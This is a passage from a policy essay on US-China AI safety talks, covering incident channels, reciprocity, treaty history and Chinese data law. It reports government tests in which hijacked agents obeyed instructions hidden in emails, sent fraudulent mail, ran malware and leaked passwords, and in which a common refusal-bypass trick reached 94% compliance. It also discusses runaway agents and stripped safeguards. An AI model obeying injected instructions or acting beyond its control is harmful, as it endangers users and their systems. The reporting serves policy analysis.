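But the writers got their material from a British newspaper, and OpenAI itself publicly described the Hugging Face breach. If a failure will become public within weeks anyway, a confidential report gives Beijing only early notice and an official statement to quote. The objection is stronger for failures that would otherwise stay secret, such as a near miss inside a laboratory. Silence also carries a propaganda risk. If Chinese defenders discovered an American agent in a ministry's computers before Washington had said anything, Beijing could accuse the United States of an attack and a cover-up, and many governments would find the charge believable.

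A different worry is that talks lend China standing as a responsible power in AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, described Chinese diplomats' "AI governance" offensive as a threat to American leadership in technology. Mao's answer to the distillation charge fits that description. She rejected the charge and called China and the United States major AI powers that should cooperate more. A shared channel makes China's claim to equal rank with the United States more plausible to countries deciding whose standards to adopt.

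However, China gained most of that benefit from the September announcement that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue. A later incident report would add little to its prestige. The United States also opened a hotline to Moscow in 1963 without endorsing Soviet ideas about government. The objection about standing is stronger against joint statements and summits than against a working line between duty officers.

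### Chinese models in American products

Safety information that helps a rival can also help the sender, because Americans use Chinese AI. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family on the platform, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China. When an American company builds its customer service on a Chinese model, its customers depend on whatever safeguards the Chinese developer put in.

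Those safeguards have been poor. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Some tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

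Newer government tests have focused on what Chinese models can do rather than how well they resist misuse. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, including whether it could build a complete attack on a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). But the House Homeland Security Committee reported that by September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest model as capable of building attacks, or nearly so, as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

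Whether better Chinese safeguards would protect Americans depends on who is trying to defeat the safeguards. An American shop owner who uses a Chinese model wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove the protection. Explaining to DeepSeek how American developers train agents to ignore hidden instructions would therefore help that shop directly, but it would also make Chinese agents more dependable everywhere else.

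Teaching Chinese developers to train better refusals would only briefly delay a criminal who downloads one of their models. The House committees noted that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

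Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that is harder to remove deliberately. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that models trained without text on biological threats still had little knowledge of the subject even after extensive retraining. They published the method, so Chinese developers can already use it. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, because the same understanding of code that lets a model repair flaws also lets it exploit them.

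## Judging what China would send back

An American official who accepts the risks of sending a safety report can still object that China will send nothing back. Journalists and outside investigators often expose American companies' failures, while a Chinese company's failure may never become known outside the ministry that learns of it. If the United States reports its accidents and China does not, China learns from both countries' mistakes and the United States learns only from its own.

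How much China's reciprocity matters depends on why Washington sends a report. If American AI agents are loose in a Chinese ministry's network, a warning makes Beijing less likely to retaliate for an accident, even if China never sends a warning back. Sharing test methods and explanations of causes protects the sender less directly, so a government has more reason to ask for something in exchange. Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), and Beijing wants reciprocity too. Counting reports would be a poor way to measure reciprocity. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian health service were American in both cases, so even an honest exchange might begin with more American reports than Chinese ones.

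### The Geneva talks

The objectors' main evidence is a single meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier that their experts should talk. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, an American official said beforehand that Washington wanted to exchange views on technical risks and was not seeking particular deliverables. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

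Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also call the delegations mismatched and say that the discussion veered into politics and trade as a result.

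The official participant lists don't show whether China sent people who understand AI to its talks with the United States. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, along with the foreign ministry. Those agencies employ AI experts, but neither government named any delegates except the chairs. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, recorded a "stern stance" on American restrictions.

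Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, said in May 2026 that Beijing had used earlier AI safety meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. She also said Beijing had often sent foreign ministry staff without technical expertise. These staff could learn a good deal about American policy and intentions but were poorly placed to pick up engineering knowledge, so her account is weak evidence that the meetings leaked AI capabilities.

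Hart nevertheless supported new talks, because she considered the subject too dangerous to ignore. She proposed judging China's seriousness by whether its technical experts took part. The talks of September 2026 were inconclusive at best by that test, since economic officials led both sides.

### Dialogue under pressure

McGuire wrote in May 2026, shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing, that China sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He thought the Chinese government worried more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He estimated the gap at eight months and thought Beijing believed it could catch up. Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called American chip controls their biggest constraint, and a regular dialogue would give them a place to push for looser ones. McGuire expected China to refuse any agreement that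 slowed its progress, and probably to break one if it signed, because nobody could verify compliance.

He supported this with the history of arms control, on which he had also worked in government. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders have also had no scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow achieved nothing in nuclear negotiations until that crisis frightened them both, and nine months later they had signed agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests.

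McGuire saw three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope China responded in good faith, wait for an AI disaster, or tighten the controls until China feared the American lead enough to bargain. He favored tightening the controls, which he estimated could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. He thought any dialogue in the meantime should cover only safety and exclude export controls.

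McGuire's evidence from Geneva shows Chinese officials lobbying for chips, which American negotiators can refuse to discuss. It doesn't show them extracting know-how from safety information, and he did not conclude that the United States should stop talking. The administration partly followed his advice when it kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened them in November, though he wanted it to close every remaining loophole. China's agreement to the incident channel doesn't refute him, because a channel for warnings doesn't slow China's AI development.

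MacCarthy and Schonander replied that McGuire was treating the dialogue as a negotiation. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly and describe how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. Neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. They called this arrangement "parallel", a word they borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute. Its weakness is that a country that shares little breaks no promise. If Chinese experts take notes and say little, their American colleagues can only respond by sharing less next time. That is a reasonable safeguard if the meetings are frequent and each one discloses little, but it would not help after a single large disclosure.

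### Lessons from broken treaties

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, cites two failed treaties as a case against signing anything with China. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave and began to build without limits, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but broke it, secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

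The institute blamed both failures on the fact that compliance was hard to check and countries lost little by defecting. It argued that AI would be worse on both counts, since an observer cannot tell a research programme that respects a treaty from one that violates it, and AI has nothing to measure like a battleship's tonnage. This explanation fits the naval case less well than the biological one, because ships are hard to hide and Japan left openly. But the convention is a strong precedent against limits on AI research when nobody can inspect for compliance.

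Countries that obeyed the naval treaty went without ships, and those that obeyed the convention went without weapons, so a cheat gained a military advantage. A government that uses a warning line to tell a rival about a runaway agent gives up only the information in the warning. If China never sends a warning back, the United States is no weaker, apart from whatever its own messages revealed.

Part of the lesson carries over. If the line were silent, Washington would have no easy way to tell whether nothing had happened or Beijing was hiding something. An American agency that took silence as reassurance and watched Chinese AI less closely would repeat the mistake of the countries that trusted the convention. A government could also send a false warning to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident caused by a runaway agent. The recipient therefore needs its own way to investigate what happened.

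The R Street Institute itself endorsed crisis channels and cited the Cold War hotline as a good example. It worried that talks would gradually lead to binding limits, particularly with the Treasury in charge, because it considered the Treasury unqualified to set technical standards for AI. For example, two governments that have agreed on which incidents to report might next agree on which tests would have prevented them, and then on which models to hold back until they pass. But each step would need a new decision, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

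A better precedent for a warning line is a case where communication failed without anyone having to cheat. Lim and Kok recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

### What Chinese law allows

A Chinese official who wanted to send a full report would first have to consider the country's data and secrecy laws. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers nearly everything such a report could contain, because it defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. According to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the law grades data by its importance and by the harm a leak or misuse could do. Regions and government departments list the important data in their own fields. Core national data, which concerns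 matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy, gets stricter protection.

Article 31 covers sending important data abroad. Operators of critical infrastructure must follow the Cybersecurity Law, and everyone else must follow rules that the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, writes with other departments. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in serious cases and may lose its licence.

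Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) noted that the article also applies to multinational companies' operations in China. An American firm therefore cannot avoid it by asking its own Chinese office for the files.

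Suppose an agent built by a company in Hangzhou broke into an American hospital's network. If the FBI asked the company for the agent's logs, Article 36 would bar the company from handing them over without permission. If the company offered the logs to an American AI testing office, Article 36 might not apply, because testing is not obviously law enforcement. But Article 31 would apply if the logs contained important data, such as details of a Chinese power grid that the agent had also entered.

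Neither article would stop the Chinese government from telling Washington that the agent was loose and that the company was trying to shut it down. Article 36 requires approval from the government itself, and it allows Chinese authorities to answer foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 38 requires officials to protect trade secrets they learn in their work, which could keep a technical explanation out of the message but would hardly prevent the warning itself.

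Data law would be a poor excuse if Beijing failed to send a bare warning. The law mainly prevents Chinese companies from sending data abroad without their government's approval. A laboratory in Hangzhou could not safely send its files to an American laboratory during an emergency, and waiting for approval could use up the hours when the files would help most. American companies face a milder version of the problem when the details they want to send need an export licence.

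The effect of China's secrecy law is harder to predict. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists science and technology, economic development and diplomatic activity among the fields in which information can be a state secret. Information about an AI failure would become secret only if officials classified it through a legal procedure. But the lowest of the three levels of secrecy requires only that a leak would harm national security or interests, and an embarrassing failure at a leading company could meet that standard.

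The 2024 revision also covers "work secrets", a broader category of sensitive information produced by government bodies and related enterprises, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. The revision requires safeguards for data that could become secret when combined with other data. It also lets central authorities delegate the power to classify in urgent situations, and an AI accident may well count as one. An engineer who can't tell how officials will later classify a log therefore has good reason not to send it.

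Under Chinese law, information that China has promised a foreign country to keep confidential can be a state secret. Beijing could therefore give an American warning legal protection, which could reassure American officials, but that protection might also slow the warning's delivery to a Chinese hospital that needed it.

### The fear of containment

Chinese companies may be unwilling to share even when the law allows it. In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials and scholars but could not get many of the meetings they wanted, including ones with some leading technology companies. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called that "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights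 growing AI caution*).

Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies also had their own reasons to refuse, since the visitors were gathering material for a report to Congress on national security while Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. American companies turn down Chinese requests as well. MacCarthy and Schonander reported that Anthropic's chief executive refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the company's Mythos model.

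Chinese commentators suspect that the United States wants safety talks in order to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi said in July that AI must stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, had made a similar complaint in April about the American campaign against distillation, warning in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that talk of security could become a tool for excluding competitors.

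A participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries' experts gives the fullest account of these suspicions in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* He wrote that some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. These observers think the United States uses safety talks to stay ahead. McGuire, who thinks China uses the talks to catch up, would do little to change their minds with his plan, since he openly recommended widening the American lead before negotiating.

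Their more specific objections mostly concern testing. To examine a model thoroughly, an outsider may need its training data, code and trained parameters. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let American intelligence collect all three, along with sensitive industrial or government data. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's inner workings unacceptable. Others worry that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, or that Congress or a later president would abandon it and use China's concessions as evidence of bad behaviour.

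A bare warning requires no inspection, so most of these objections do not apply to it, but the last one does. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company had lost control of a model, American officials could cite the admission when proposing sanctions on that company. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Bessent had already floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A presidential promise not to use incident reports this way would help, but it would not bind Congress.

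Xiao criticized Washington for seeking a dialogue while it expanded sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted to discuss. She recommended pausing new restrictions just before each round of talks, which is nearly the opposite of McGuire's advice. The events of 2026 do not clearly support either recommendation. China agreed to the channel in the same month that American agencies accused its companies of distillation, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety three days after the November chip restrictions. Pressure did not stop Chinese leaders from talking, but there is no public sign that it made them share more.

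### What talks can reveal

Some former American officials think the United States would gain information even from a disappointing dialogue. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that Washington learns from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This gives American hawks a good reason to attend, but Chinese officials who expect their vulnerabilities to be exploited have good reason to say little.

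Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had described China's motives similarly before Geneva, telling the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence through such discussions and to look like a responsible power. Hart objects that China came to gather information, but Chu wants American officials to do the same. The United States may even have more to gain than China, because so much about American AI is already public. But it gains only if the Chinese delegates know something and are willing to say it, so Hart's test of who attends is useful.

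The number of papers Chinese researchers publish each month on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cited. Chinese companies were less forthcoming, and only five of ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year. An American official could reasonably ask for the missing results before sharing unpublished American ones.

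Sun Chenghao argues that the incident channel needs shared vulnerability, not trust. His argument is most convincing for accidents that cross the border. If a Chinese agent were inside an American power company's network, Beijing would have a strong interest in explaining itself before Washington decided that it was under attack. Sun told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. The argument is weaker for a near miss inside a Chinese laboratory, which Beijing could keep quiet at little risk to itself, even though Americans might learn a lot from it.
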